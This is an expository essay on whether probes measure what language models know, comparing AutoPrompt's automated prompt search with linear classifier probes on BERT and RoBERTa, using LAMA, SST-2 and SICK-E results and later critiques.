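# Whether Probes Measure What a Language Model Knows: AutoPrompt Compared with Classifier Probes

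## Language models, probes and what it means to say a model knows something

A language model is a neural network trained on a large body of text to predict words. In the process, it also learns some of the information in the text, such as which city is the capital of which country. Researchers use probes to find out what a model has learned. A probe is any procedure that tests whether a model knows or represents something, such as a fact, a word's part of speech, or the difference between a true sentence and a false one.

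There are two main kinds of probe. With a prompt probe, the researcher gives the model a question as text and reads the model's own prediction. With a classifier probe, the researcher instead trains a separate classifier on the numbers the model computes internally and checks whether it can recover the fact from them. The two can give different results for the same model. In *AUTOPROMPT* (2020), Shin, Razeghi and colleagues proposed searching for good prompts automatically as an alternative to classifier probes, arguing that a trained classifier can find things the model never learned. Whether they are right depends on what a probe's success or failure is evidence of.

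### How a masked language model fills a blank

Much of the early work on probes used BERT, a model that Devlin, Chang and colleagues built at Google (*BERT*, 2018). BERT is a masked language model, which means it learns by filling in blanks. Software first cuts the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary of 30,000. The training text was English Wikipedia and a large collection of books, 3.3 billion words in total. The training program picked 15 percent of the tokens at random, replaced most of them with a mask token, and adjusted the model's weights to make the original tokens more probable. Nobody gave BERT a list of facts, so it holds information about Dante only because that information helped it predict missing words.

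Between the text and the guess lie the layers, of which the smaller version, BERT-base, has 12. The model starts with a list of 768 numbers for each token. Each layer then computes a new list for every token, drawing on the previous layer's lists for all the tokens in the passage. These lists are the hidden states. A passage of eight tokens gives 96 of them, twelve per token. At the end the model takes the last hidden state at the position of the blank, *h*, and converts it into a probability for every token in the vocabulary. In outline:

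*p* = softmax(*Wh* + *b*)

The matrix *W* has one row of learned numbers for each vocabulary token, so *Wh* contains one raw score per token. The vector *b* adds a fixed adjustment to each score, and the softmax function turns the scores into probabilities that sum to one.

Unlike BERT, the models behind today's chatbots compute each hidden state only from the tokens to its left. They write by predicting the next token, appending it and repeating. BERT uses the words on both sides of a blank, which makes it good at filling gaps but poor at writing. Its answer is one ranked list of words for one blank. A text generator's answer may run to many tokens, and it can change with the wording of the question and the rule for choosing each token. *Inside-Out* (Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues, 2025) points out that such a rule can lead a model to write a wrong answer even when it assigns a correct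 one a higher probability. Developers also train current models further to answer questions, and many of these models produce pages of reasoning before answering. Results on BERT therefore may not apply to them.

### One fact, two probes

Take the fact that Dante was born in Florence. A prompt probe gives BERT the text "Dante was born in ____" and reads the most probable token for the blank. Jiang, Xu and colleagues (2019), in *How Can We Know What Language Models Know?*, write the rule as

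*ŷ* = argmax *P*(*y′* | *x*, *t*), with *y′* ranging over the vocabulary,

where *x* is the subject (Dante) and *t* is the template, the sentence with its gaps. If *ŷ* is "Florence", the model passes. The researcher trains nothing and never looks inside the model.

The Dante sentence is an illustration from *Language Models as Knowledge Bases?*, by Petroni, Rocktäschel and colleagues. The paper's real outputs show how coarse the top-word rule can be. The composer Francesco Bartolomeo Conti was also born in Florence. For his birthplace, the larger version, BERT-large, gave Rome and Florence a probability of roughly one in six each, with Naples just behind. Rome was ahead by a margin that disappears with rounding, so the rule records a failure.

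A classifier probe for the same fact takes more work. The researcher collects a few thousand people whose birthplaces are on record, runs a sentence about each of them through BERT (one that leaves the birthplace out), and saves a hidden state from some chosen layer, say the one at the person's name. BERT's weights stay fixed throughout. The researcher then trains a classifier to predict the city from the saved numbers, and tests it on people whom the training list did not include. The simplest such classifier is a linear probe, which Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, write (for parts of speech rather than cities) as

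*y* ~ softmax(*Ah* + *b*)

*h* is the hidden state and *A* has one row for each possible answer. With 100 cities and BERT-base, the probe has 100 × 768 + 100 = 76,900 adjustable numbers. More elaborate probes put one or more nonlinear layers between the hidden state and the answer.

This formula has the same form as BERT's own output step, but BERT learned *W* from billions of words of running text, while the probe learns *A* from the experimenter's list of people and cities. This difference makes the method attractive, because *A* can pick up information that *W* misses, but it also causes most of the method's problems. Belinkov (2021), in *Probing Classifiers*, traces the approach back to 2015, when two groups trained classifiers on word vectors to predict grammatical and semantic properties. He stresses that a probe's score depends on the classifier and its labelled data as well as on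 the model and its training data, so a reader can learn very little from a bare figure like 87.8 percent.

### The LAMA benchmark

Petroni and colleagues turned the fill-in-the-blank test into a benchmark called LAMA (LAnguage Model Analysis). Its facts are mostly triples of a subject, a relation and an object, such as (Dante, born-in, Florence). The largest part draws on Wikidata, a public database of such triples, and has 34,039 facts across 41 relations, with at most 1,000 per relation. Smaller parts cover facts about births and deaths from Wikipedia, common-sense statements (ravens can fly), and 305 reading-comprehension questions reworded as fill-in-the-blank statements.

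The team wrote one template by hand for each Wikidata relation. They used only single-token objects, because longer answers require a search procedure whose settings would obscure what they wanted to measure. They also had every model rank the same set of about 21,000 tokens, since a larger vocabulary gives a model more wrong answers to choose from. The score is the share of facts for which the model ranks the right object first, ignoring any other correct objects.

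BERT-large scored 32.3 percent on the Wikidata part, and the right object was among its top ten words for about 60 percent of those facts. It scored much higher on one-to-one relations like capital-of (74.5 percent) than on many-to-many ones (24.3 percent). On place of birth, which LAMA tests with a separate set of 2,937 facts, it scored only 16.1 percent. These 2019 figures shaped the later argument, though newer models have long since overtaken the ones tested.

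Petroni and colleagues treated 32.3 percent as a lower bound on what BERT had learned. They had noticed that for some relations other templates did better and others did worse, so a score from one template could miss facts the model knows. They compared this to a database that stores a relation under the name works-for and returns nothing to a user who asks for is-working-for, although it holds the facts.

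The argument is weak because it treats every correct answer as knowledge. Jiang and colleagues observe that more than half of the right answers for the relation "native language" are French, and that a program that always names a relation's most common object scores 22.0 percent across the 41 relations. Petroni and colleagues themselves warn that BERT may simply have learned which names tend to occur near which places. The score is therefore a sound lower bound on how many of these blanks BERT can fill correctly under some wording, but it is a lower bound on knowledge only if a well-informed guess counts as knowledge.

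### Five claims behind one word

*Defining Knowledge* (Fierro, Dhar and colleagues, 2024) compared how researchers in the field had used the word "knowledge" with five definitions from philosophy, and found that they had used it "somewhat haphazardly". In May 2026, *Beyond Questions* noted that the field still had no agreed practical definition. Writers have used "knows" or "knowledge" for at least five different claims that a successful probe might support.

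In the weakest sense, a model knows something if the information is *decodable*, meaning that some stated class of classifier can predict it from the hidden states. Amos Azaria and Tom Mitchell use "knows" in this sense in the title of their 2023 paper, "The Internal State of an LLM Knows When It's Lying". According to *Lies, Damned Lies, and Distributional Language Statistics* (2024), their classifier told true sentences from false ones 71 percent of the time, compared with 53 percent when they asked the model directly with five worked examples.

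Even this modest claim requires care about what the classifier has decoded. Klein (2026), in *Decodability Is Not Validity*, compares two scores, *T* and *T* + *αN*, where *T* is the property of interest, *N* is some other attribute, both are 0 or 1, and *α* is between 0 and 1. Both scores rank every positive example above every negative one, so both look perfect, but the second also changes with *N*. Klein found the same problem in probes for whether a restaurant review praises the service, trained on reviews in which opinions of food and service agreed 90 percent of the time. Among probes of equivalent accuracy on one model, rewriting only the part about the food shifted the "service" score by 54 to 83 percent of the gap between good and bad service. In the Dante case, the other attribute would be the language of the name. A probe that has learned to match Italian names with Italian cities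 will do fairly well on people who weren't in its training data, without decoding anyone's birthplace.

Some researchers want to claim further that the information is *easy to extract*, meaning that a simple classifier or a handful of examples is enough. Belinkov reports that terms like "readability" and "extractability" often go undefined, though he thinks comparisons of how extractable a property is can be justified. Gekhman and colleagues come close to making ease of extraction part of the definition of knowledge. They define a model's knowledge relative to a scoring method, as the share of pairs of correct and incorrect answers in which the method ranks the correct answer higher. Their method for "internal" knowledge is a linear classifier on hidden states, so by this measure a model's internal knowledge is limited to what a linear classifier can rank correctly.

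A different claim is that a model acquired an ability during pretraining. Shin and colleagues started from the question of how to tell whether it did. Once developers have trained a model further on a particular task, it is hard to tell whether an ability comes from the original training on text or from the later stage. A classifier probe raises the same difficulty because it adds its own training stage. When Shin and colleagues write of what a model "knows", they mean what it learned in pretraining.

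Another claim is that *the model uses it*. Decodability alone is not evidence of this, as *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of interpretability research, points out. A hidden state might carry Dante's birthplace as a by-product that no later computation uses. Some philosophers make use part of the definition of representation. *Representation in large language models* (2025) describes Harding's criterion, on which a pattern of activity represents something only if the system uses that information to perform its task. One of the five definitions of knowledge in Fierro and colleagues, drawn from J. L. Austin, has a similar requirement that a known fact should support correct predictions about related matters. A model that knows which club Lionel Messi plays for should also get his league right, and if an engineer edits the club, the league should change accordingly.

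Last, the model may be able to *express* the information in its answers. Petroni and colleagues used this sense, counting a model as knowing a fact if it fills in the blank correctly. Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues (2026) set a much stricter test in *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?*. They say a model "encodes" a fact if it can supply the answer from the original passage up to that point, either alone or followed by a question. It "knows" the fact only if it answers each of four differently framed questions correctly in more than half of its gradable attempts. Two of those questions run in reverse, from the object back to the subject.

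Any fact the model expresses can also be decoded from its last hidden state. If BERT's top word for the blank is "Florence", BERT's own output step produces that word from the last hidden state at the blank. But the model does not necessarily express every fact that can be decoded, because a probe with a newly trained matrix may recover a birthplace that never gets near the top of the model's own list.

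### Two opposite errors

A classifier probe can succeed because the classifier has learned the task. Hewitt and Liang point out that as long as the hidden states preserve the input without loss, a flexible enough probe with enough examples can learn any task from them, even if nothing about the task was present in the model beforehand. To gauge this risk, they devised control tasks, which have random labels. Tiago Pimentel and colleagues don't consider this an error. In *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020), they argue that learning the task is no different from probing for it in terms of information, and that researchers should use the best classifier they can get.

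A prompt probe can fail because the prompt is poor. Jiang and colleagues asked BERT to complete "DirectX is developed by ____", and it ranked Intel first with a probability of about 0.35, ahead of Microsoft at 0.11. When they used "____ released the DirectX" instead, Microsoft came first. Anyone who had tried only the first prompt would have concluded that BERT lacked the fact.

Much stronger models show the same weakness. Calderon and colleagues tested 13 of them on 2,150 facts from Wikipedia. GPT-5 and Gemini-3 encoded 95 to 98 percent of the facts but could not recall 25 to 33 percent when they had to answer without reasoning first. Reversed questions were especially hard. A model may be able to say that Oasis played their first concert at the Boardwalk club but fail when asked which band did so. With multiple-choice options, however, the models did no worse on reversed questions than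 on direct ones. Calderon and colleagues suggest that the right question may bring out some of the knowledge that seems buried in hidden states. The title of an October 2026 paper, *Do Hidden States Know More Than the Model Says? Mostly Not*, indicates that this is still in dispute.

Both prompts and classifiers, however, can overstate or understate what a model knows. A model can answer a prompt correctly by a lucky guess, as the French speakers in LAMA show. A linear probe will miss information that the hidden states hold in a nonlinear form, and Belinkov quotes early work that took low accuracy to mean the information was absent. A larger classifier reduces that risk but is more likely to have learned the task by itself.

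## How AutoPrompt searches for a prompt, and how it compared with linear probes

Shin and colleagues developed AutoPrompt because they distrusted classifier probes, whose high accuracy may come from their own training. They raised a similar objection to attention visualization, which shows how heavily a model weighs each word of a passage when processing the others. These weights may correlate with the model's knowledge without being caused by it.

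They also complained that classifiers can test only certain kinds of knowledge. A classifier assigns one of a fixed set of labels to a word or passage, and much of what a model might know does not fit that form. *When Life Gives You LMs, Probe Them for Knowledge*, a UC Irvine thesis on the same work, notes that classifier probes are difficult to design for facts in particular. For example, a probe for Dante's birthplace can only output a city on the researcher's list.

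With a prompt probe, any token in the vocabulary can be the answer, but the result depends on the prompt's wording. Jiang and colleagues had tried to find better wording by mining Wikipedia for prompts and paraphrasing the ones they had. But for a task like deciding whether one sentence contradicts another, it isn't obvious what prompt to write. AutoPrompt uses an optimizer to choose the words.

### The search, step by step

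The search starts from a template, which fixes where the input goes, where the blank goes, and where the program may insert words of its own. For film reviews, the template is the review, then a few free slots, then the blank. Shin and colleagues call the words in the free slots trigger tokens. Every review gets the same trigger tokens, so the search cannot tailor the prompt to any one review. With the best ones they found for RoBERTa, the review "a real joy." becomes

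a real joy. atmosphere alot dialogue Clone totally ____.

RoBERTa is a later masked language model with the same general design as BERT. Shin and colleagues used BERT-base, which has 110 million weights, and RoBERTa-large, which has 355 million.

The model then gives every token in its vocabulary a probability of filling the blank. Each label, such as "positive", has a small set of label words, *V_y*, and the label's probability is the sum of theirs:

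*p*(*y* | prompt) = Σ *p*(blank = *w* | prompt), summed over the words *w* in *V_y*

AutoPrompt searches for trigger tokens that make the correct labels as probable as possible on a set of labelled examples. Each trigger slot starts as the mask token, and the program replaces these one at a time. Testing every replacement exactly would mean running the model once per token in the vocabulary, or about 30,000 times for a single slot in BERT. The program avoids this with a shortcut from *Universal Adversarial Triggers for Attacking and Analyzing NLP* (Wallace, Feng and colleagues, 2019), which used it to find words that make a model give wrong answers.

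The shortcut works on embeddings. A token's embedding is the list of numbers that the model looks up for it before the first layer. The program computes the gradient, *g*, which measures how fast the log-probability of the correct label rises as each number in the slot's embedding rises. For a swap from an old token to a new one, this gives a first-order estimate, meaning one that treats the effect as a straight line:

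change in log *p* ≈ (*e*_new − *e*_old) · *g*

The dot means multiplying the two lists number by number and adding the results. Because *e*_old · *g* is the same for every candidate, Shin and colleagues leave it out and rank tokens by *e*_new · *g* alone. Ranking the whole vocabulary this way takes roughly as much computation as running the model once forward and once backward.

A straight-line estimate is accurate only for small changes, and replacing a token is a large one. The program therefore keeps the top *k* tokens (10 or 100 in the sentiment experiments), puts each of them into the slot, and runs the model on a separate batch of examples to measure how probable the correct labels become. The best candidate stays for the next round. After each round, the program tests the prompt on development data, which are labelled examples that it does not use to choose replacements. When the search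 ends, it returns the prompt that scored best on the development data in any round.

To illustrate one swap with invented numbers, suppose each embedding has only two dimensions, the slot holds "the", the model gives the correct label a probability of 0.30, and the gradient is (1.0, −0.5).

| Token (invented example) | Embedding | Embedding · gradient | Estimated probability | Actual probability |
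|---|---|---|---|---|
| the (current) | (0.2, 0.2) | 0.10 | – | 0.30 |
| dialogue | (0.4, −0.8) | 0.80 | 0.60 | 0.33 |
| atmosphere | (0.9, 0.3) | 0.75 | 0.57 | 0.45 |
| invoice | (−0.5, 0.6) | −0.80 | 0.12 | not computed |

For "dialogue", the product is 0.4 × 1.0 + (−0.8) × (−0.5) = 0.80. The estimated gain in log-probability is 0.80 − 0.10 = 0.70, which would raise the probability from 0.30 to about 0.60. With *k* = 2, the program drops "invoice" and runs the model with each of the other two words. "Atmosphere" gives the higher probability, although the estimate ranked it second, and both estimates are much too high. In a real search, the program averages over a batch of reviews, and the embeddings have 768 numbers for BERT-base or 1,024 for RoBERTa-large.

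The procedure doesn't select for grammar or sense, so the winning prompts look like "atmosphere alot dialogue Clone totally". The search is also greedy, changing one word at a time and keeping the best prompt so far, and Shin and colleagues acknowledge that this makes it brittle. A poor result may only mean that the search got stuck.

### Choosing the label words

For a birthplace, the answer is a word, so the program can look up the probability of "Florence". A label like "positive" or "contradiction" has no obvious word to stand for it, so Shin and colleagues choose the label words automatically in two steps.

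First, they train a logistic classifier to predict the label from *h*, the hidden state at the blank:

*p*(*y* | *h*) ∝ exp(*h* · *y* + *β_y*)

The *y* on the right is a vector of learned numbers for the label, and *β_y* is a learned adjustment. Second, for every word in the vocabulary, they feed the finished classifier that word's row of the model's output matrix *W* instead of a hidden state, and they keep the words that score highest for each label. The reasoning is that a word's row has a large product with *h* when the model is about to predict that word, and the label's vector has a large product with *h* when that label is correct. If the row and the label's vector point in similar directions, the model will tend to predict the word when the label applies.

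For sentiment, this produces both sensible and odd choices. RoBERTa's positive words include "marvelous" and "philanthrop", and its negative ones "worse" and "incompetence". BERT's negative words include "unconstitutional". The other task was natural language inference, which means classifying whether one sentence entails another, contradicts it, or is neutral. The words for contradiction make sense ("nobody", "nor"), but those for neutral are fragments such as "ponents" and "lary". Accuracy followed the same pattern. When RoBERTa predicted contradiction, it was right 84.9 percent of the time, compared with 65.1 percent for entailment and 57.3 percent for neutral. For BERT the figures were 74.9, 54.4 and 36.8 percent. Shin and colleagues suggest that the method may work best for concepts that are easy to express in ordinary words. If so, the score partly measures how well the vocabulary suits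 the labels.

The label words mattered more than the length of the prompt. On sentiment analysis, using three words per label instead of one raised accuracy by about 5 points for BERT and 10 for RoBERTa, while changing the number of trigger tokens had little effect.

AutoPrompt's first step trains a linear probe, although the paper describes the method as a "parameter-free" alternative to existing probes. The probe is a logistic classifier on the hidden state at the blank. For three labels on BERT-base it has 3 × 768 + 3 = 2,307 adjustable numbers, and like any other classifier probe it needs labelled examples. The search for trigger tokens needs them too, and Shin and colleagues list the need for labels as a drawback compared with hand-written prompts. Their experiments on facts skip the classifier because the answers are already words, but the search still learns from labelled facts. It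 raised BERT's LAMA score from 31.1 to 43.3 percent.

A better defence of AutoPrompt than calling it "parameter-free" is that very little of what it learns in training survives into the final test. The program discards the classifier and keeps only a short list of words. BERT's vocabulary has about 30,000 tokens, so choosing one token conveys at most 15 bits of information. The largest sentiment prompts had six trigger tokens and five label words for each of two labels, which makes 16 choices and less than 240 bits. A linear probe for the same task on BERT-base has 1,538 parameters, or about 49,000 bits at the usual 32 bits each. These are upper limits, and a trained probe uses only part of its capacity. Still, 240 bits leave little room for a method of telling good reviews from bad ones, so most of that ability must come from the model.

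However, a short input can also redirect abilities that a model acquired for something else. *WARP* (Hambardzumyan, Khachatrian and May, 2021) describes earlier work in which researchers surrounded pictures of handwritten digits with an optimized pattern of pixels. The pattern made a network trained to classify photographs classify the digits instead. The network had not known how to classify digits all along, at least in the sense of having learned the task in its original training. The parallel with prompts is loose, because the pattern had far more adjustable numbers than a prompt of a few words.

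### Eight comparisons with linear probes

Shin and colleagues compared AutoPrompt with linear probes on sentiment and inference. For sentiment they used SST-2, a standard set of film-review sentences labeled positive or negative, and for inference they used SICK-E, a set of about 10,000 sentence pairs. Neutral pairs make up 56.7 percent of the standard SICK-E, so they also built two balanced versions, one with all three labels and one with only entailment and contradiction. They tested two models on each of the four test sets, for eight comparisons in total. Scores are percentages of correct answers on the test data.

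| Test set | Model | AutoPrompt | Linear probe | Hand-written prompt | Fine-tuned model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SST-2 | BERT | 82.3 | 83.4 | 63.2 | 93.5 |
| SST-2 | RoBERTa | 91.4 | 88.8 | 85.2 | 96.7 |
| SICK-E, standard | BERT | 62.3 | 68.0 | – | 86.7 |
| SICK-E, standard | RoBERTa | 65.0 | 72.6 | – | – |
| SICK-E, balanced, three labels | BERT | 55.4 | 49.5 | – | 84.0 |
| SICK-E, balanced, three labels | RoBERTa | 69.3 | 49.4 | – | – |
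| SICK-E, two labels | BERT | 85.7 | 91.9 | – | 95.6 |
| SICK-E, two labels | RoBERTa | 87.3 | 91.1 | – | – |

The linear probe was more accurate in five of the eight comparisons. It won four of the six on SICK-E, by 3.8 to 7.6 points. Shin and colleagues nonetheless write that AutoPrompt has "comparable or higher accuracy" on SICK-E. That is true of the average (70.8 percent for AutoPrompt and 70.4 for the linear probes), but the average depends heavily on one result, AutoPrompt's 20-point lead with RoBERTa on the balanced three-label version. They also call AutoPrompt comparable to a fine-tuned BERT on the two-label version, where the gap is 8 to 10 points.

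Even the balanced version is less favourable to AutoPrompt than it looks, because the linear probes' scores on it are suspiciously low. BERT's probe distinguished entailment from contradiction with 91.9 percent accuracy when those were the only labels. A probe that did the same on the balanced set, and never predicted "neutral", would get about 92 percent of two thirds of the pairs right, or 61 percent overall. A linear probe with three labels can express that strategy, yet the reported score is 49.5 percent. Unless the pairs in the two versions differ a good deal, either something must have gone wrong in training this probe or it had too few examples. A score of 61 percent would have beaten AutoPrompt's 55.4 on BERT but fallen well short of its 69.3 on RoBERTa, so the RoBERTa result is the strongest evidence for AutoPrompt on inference.

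On the standard version, AutoPrompt scored only 5.6 points (BERT) and 8.3 points (RoBERTa) higher than a program that always answers "neutral". Shin and colleagues explain that when the training data is unbalanced, the search often finds prompts that just make the most common label more probable. A prompt needs very little information to do this, so keeping prompts small does not prevent it.

The sentiment results are closer. AutoPrompt did better than the linear probe by 2.6 points with RoBERTa and worse by 1.1 with BERT, although BERT's linear probe had led by 4.3 on the development data. The two methods therefore give roughly the same estimate of what the models can do on this task. This suggests that the linear probes' accuracy did not come mainly from what the classifiers had learned by themselves, because in that case one might expect them to do much better than a handful of words could.

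The gap between searched and hand-written prompts is much larger. Before running the search, Shin and colleagues wrote a prompt that added "this movie was ____." to each review and compared the probabilities of "fantastic" and "terrible". BERT scored 63.2 percent with this prompt, not far above guessing, and 82.3 percent with the searched prompt and the same weights. RoBERTa improved by only 6.2 points, and that gain may come as much from the label words as from the trigger tokens. The hand-written prompt used one word for each label, and going from one automatically chosen word to three raised the score by about 10 points.

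Fine-tuning, which adjusts all of the model's weights on the labelled examples, did better than either kind of probe in every available comparison. This is expected, and it isn't evidence of what the model knew beforehand. With little data, the order could change. After correcting a bug in their first experiments, Shin and colleagues found that fine-tuning still did better on sentiment, but AutoPrompt could do better on the balanced inference data.

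Later studies cast doubt on the idea that searched prompts beat hand-written ones. In *Cutting Down on Prompts and Parameters*, Logan, Balažević and colleagues (2021), a team that included three of AutoPrompt's five authors, ran the search on RoBERTa with 16 training and 16 development examples per label. Across eight datasets, the searched prompts did worse on average than manual ones. In *Revisiting Automated Prompting*, Zhou, Zhao and colleagues (2023) tested six datasets with 8, 16, 100 and 1,000 examples per label, and AutoPrompt beat the manual prompt in 3 of the 24 cases. They fine-tuned the model along with every prompt, so their scores are weak evidence of what it knew beforehand. They also chose each manual prompt from four to six candidates by performance on labelled data, so the manual prompts involved a small search too. Shin and colleagues' sentiment result used far more labelled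 data, the 67,349 training examples in SST-2, and took two days of computation on eight graphics processors. A searched prompt gives a tighter lower bound than a hand-written one only when the search has enough data.

### What differed besides the method

The table can't show whether prompting or classification is the better way to find out what a model knows, because the two procedures differed in several ways, any of which could explain a higher score for AutoPrompt. The linear probe averaged the hidden states of all the tokens in the passage, while AutoPrompt used the state at the blank, where the model had been pretrained to collect information that helps predict a missing word. The linear probe produced its answer with a newly trained matrix, while AutoPrompt used the model's own output step and a list of words. Only AutoPrompt added trigger tokens and a blank to the input.

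Hambardzumyan and colleagues happened to run an experiment that separates some of them. Like Shin and colleagues, they kept the weights of RoBERTa-large fixed. They first trained a linear classifier on averaged token states. Then they added a mask token to the input and trained a linear classifier on the state at that position, without any prompt. Finally, they added up to 20 prompt vectors. These are lists of numbers used in place of word embeddings, and training can adjust them freely, so they need not match any real word.

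| Task | Classifier on averaged states | Classifier at the blank, no prompt | Classifier at the blank, 20 prompt vectors |
|---|---|---|---|
| SST-2 (sentiment) | 88.4 | 89.8 | 96.0 |
| MNLI (inference) | 64.2 | 70.9 | 88.2 |
| RTE (inference) | 59.2 | 72.2 | 75.8 |
| QQP (paraphrase) | 74.9 | 77.1 | 84.5 |
| CoLA (grammaticality) | 48.9 | 32.8 | 60.6 |

The figures are scores on development data, and the measure varies from task to task, so they are comparable only within a row. Using the state at the blank instead of the average raised the score on four of these five tasks, including by 13 points on RTE, and lowered it on grammaticality. Some of the gain may come from an extra pretrained layer, since Hambardzumyan and colleagues passed the state at the blank through the first part of the model's output step before classifying it. They attribute the weak results on grammaticality to the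 difficulty of recasting that task as filling in a blank.

For inference, then, averaging hurts a linear probe, and part of AutoPrompt's advantage on the balanced SICK-E data could come from reading the right position. On sentiment, the position made little difference (1.4 points) and the prompt vectors made more (6.2 points). A prompt can therefore contribute something that a linear classifier on the unprompted input misses, which is plausible because a prompt changes what all the layers compute, whereas a linear probe leaves the hidden states unchanged.

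The experiment does not isolate the remaining difference, between a trained matrix and a list of label words, because Hambardzumyan and colleagues trained a vector for each label in every condition. Each of their systems is therefore still a classifier probe, with up to 25,000 adjustable numbers when it uses 20 prompt vectors. On the SST-2 development data, a single prompt vector reached 93.8 percent, compared with 91.2 for AutoPrompt's best prompt. Hambardzumyan and colleagues attribute the gain to the larger search space, but a larger search space is also a reason to trust the result less if one worries that probes learn the task by themselves. With a few hundred training examples or fewer, the two methods did about equally well.

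### Near-chance scores on paraphrase and entailment

In preliminary tests, Shin and colleagues also tried two datasets on which prompting failed. The task in QQP is to decide whether two Quora questions mean the same thing, and the task in RTE, as in SICK-E, is to decide whether one passage entails another. Neither hand-written nor searched prompts did considerably better than chance. Shin and colleagues declined to conclude that BERT doesn't know about paraphrase or entailment, because they considered a prompt's score only a lower bound on what a model knows and thought some kinds of knowledge were hard to draw out with prompts. They described AutoPrompt as just one of the tools available to interpretability researchers.

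The scores in the table above support their caution, at least for RoBERTa. With no prompt, a linear classifier trained on hidden states at the blank reached 72.2 percent on RTE with only 2,490 training examples. Prompts had recovered almost nothing on the same dataset. This suggests that the prompts failed to bring out knowledge the model had, which is the reverse of the error AutoPrompt was designed to avoid. But the classifier may instead have learned entailment from its training examples, and the score alone is not enough to rule that out.

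But their caution raises a problem for the claim that BERT and RoBERTa have "some inherent knowledge of natural language inference". Shin and colleagues count success on SICK-E as evidence for this claim but do not count failure on RTE as evidence against it, although both datasets test entailment. If the models have a general grasp of inference that the right prompt can bring out, a method that works on one dataset should work reasonably well on others, and a prompt found on one should also work on the others.

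In *Evaluating the Robustness of Discrete Prompts* (2023), Ishibashi, Bollegala and colleagues tested this with the official AutoPrompt code and RoBERTa-large. They used two other inference datasets with three labels each and gave the search 200 training examples. The prompts scored 68.3 percent on CommitmentBank but only 37.7 percent on MNLI, where guessing gives about 33 percent. Prompts learned on either dataset did worse on the other. Randomly shuffling the words of the prompts lowered the CommitmentBank score to 54.2 percent, although their original order was not sensible either. A fine-tuned model with a hand-written prompt lost only 2.4 points from the same shuffling, but fine-tuning may have made that model less sensitive to wording.

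With 200 examples, the search may have settled on poor prompts and label words, so the MNLI score is weak evidence that RoBERTa has not learned inference. The poor transfer and the dependence on word order fit better with the search finding a particular string of tokens that happens to work on one dataset than with the prompts describing the task to the model. Such a string still shows that the model's weights can separate the labels on that dataset with very little help, but not that the model learned inference as a general skill in pretraining.

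## Factual recall in BERT: how much of the gain came from the training facts

AutoPrompt's clearest success was on factual recall. Shin and colleagues tested it on LAMA, a benchmark of fill-in-the-blank facts. BERT-base filled 43.3 percent of the blanks correctly with AutoPrompt's prompts, up from 31.1 percent with hand-written ones. BERT's weights were the same in both tests, so they concluded that BERT "contains more factual knowledge than previously estimated". But the search for prompts used up to 1,000 training facts for each relation, and some of the extra correct answers may have come from those facts.

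### Better prompts, higher scores

Before AutoPrompt, Jiang and colleagues tried to raise the score by finding better wordings for the prompts. Like Petroni and colleagues, they regarded any one prompt's score as a lower bound on what the model knows. They searched Wikipedia for sentences that mention both the subject and the object of a known fact, and turned the words in between into a prompt, so "Barack Obama was born in Hawaii" became "x was born in y". For sentences like "The capital of France is Paris", where important words come before the subject, they used a grammatical parser to pick out the phrase. They also translated prompts into German and back to get paraphrases. They called the collection LPAQA.

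They then chose the prompt for each relation that did best on a separate set of training facts. Paraphrases of the manual prompts scored highest, at 34.1 percent. A weighted combination of many prompts, with the weights also learned from training facts, reached 39.6 percent. When they counted a fact as correct if any of the prompts produced the right answer, the score was 52.6 percent. This last rule is too generous to measure knowledge. If someone wrote one prompt for every word in the vocabulary, and each prompt made BERT answer with that word whatever the subject, BERT would score 100 percent under the same rule.

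AutoPrompt puts the subject first, then five or seven trigger tokens, then the blank. One of its prompts for the position an athlete plays was "X ediatric striker ice baseman defensive ____". None of the training facts appeared in the test set. Shin and colleagues also barred the search from using proper nouns or any answer word from the training data, to stop it from "cheating" by putting common answers in the prompt. AutoPrompt scored 42.9 percent with five trigger tokens and 43.3 percent with seven.

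The next method used prompt vectors, which need not match any real words, in place of trigger tokens. Zhong, Friedman and Chen (2021), in *Factual Probing Is [MASK]*, called theirs OptiPrompt. Gradient descent adjusts the vectors to minimize

*L* = −(1/*N*) Σ log *P*(*o* | *s*, *v*₁, …, *v_m*)

where the sum runs over the *N* training facts for a relation, *s* is the subject, *o* is the right object and the *v*'s are the prompt vectors. BERT's own weights stay fixed. The best version starts from the embeddings of the words in the manual prompt and reaches 48.6 percent.

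| Prompts | One-to-one relations | Many-to-one | Many-to-many | All 41 relations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Manual | 68.0 | 32.4 | 24.7 | 31.1 |
| LPAQA, single prompt | 65.0 | 35.9 | 27.9 | 34.1 |
| AutoPrompt, five tokens | 58.0 | 46.5 | 34.0 | 42.2 |
| OptiPrompt | 59.6 | 54.1 | 40.1 | 48.6 |

These figures for BERT-base come from Zhong and colleagues. They got 42.2 percent with AutoPrompt's published five-token prompts, slightly less than the 42.9 percent originally reported, and suspect that a difference in vocabulary explains the gap.

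On one-to-one relations, the manual prompts did best and AutoPrompt scored 10 points lower. There are only two such relations, from a country or region to its capital and back. Zhong and colleagues suggest that few prompts elicit capitals well and that a search is unlikely to find them. But knowing the capital of France doesn't help predict the capital of any other country, so the training facts for these relations contain almost no information about the test answers. That may be a simpler explanation for why searching didn't help. Birthplaces are similar, since no one city accounts for many of them. On that relation, AutoPrompt scored 19.5 percent and the manual prompt 21.1 percent.

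Because common answers inflate the scores, Jiang and colleagues also computed accuracy separately for each distinct answer and averaged the results, so that "French" counts no more than "Welsh". Always naming the most common object scores 22.0 percent on the usual measure but only 2.2 percent on this one. The best single prompts and the manual prompts both score 22.8 percent on the stricter measure, so the gain from the single prompts disappears. The gain from the weighted combination shrinks from 8.5 points to 3.8.

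AutoPrompt's results contain a similar hint. Its training facts came from a slightly different distribution than LAMA's, so Shin and colleagues also tested on facts held out from the training collection. Compared with their scores on LAMA, the manual prompts did worse (26.4 percent) and AutoPrompt did better (45.6 percent), so AutoPrompt's lead grew from 12 points to 19. One would expect this if the search had partly fitted the prompts to the mix of answers in its training facts.

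### True and false facts in the text

Shin and colleagues also tested BERT on relation extraction, the task of picking out a fact from a sentence. They placed a sentence stating the fact before the usual prompt. BERT answered 90.7 percent correctly with AutoPrompt's prompts, 76.6 percent with LPAQA's, and 69.1 percent with the manual ones. A 2017 neural network trained specifically for relation extraction scored 58.0 percent.

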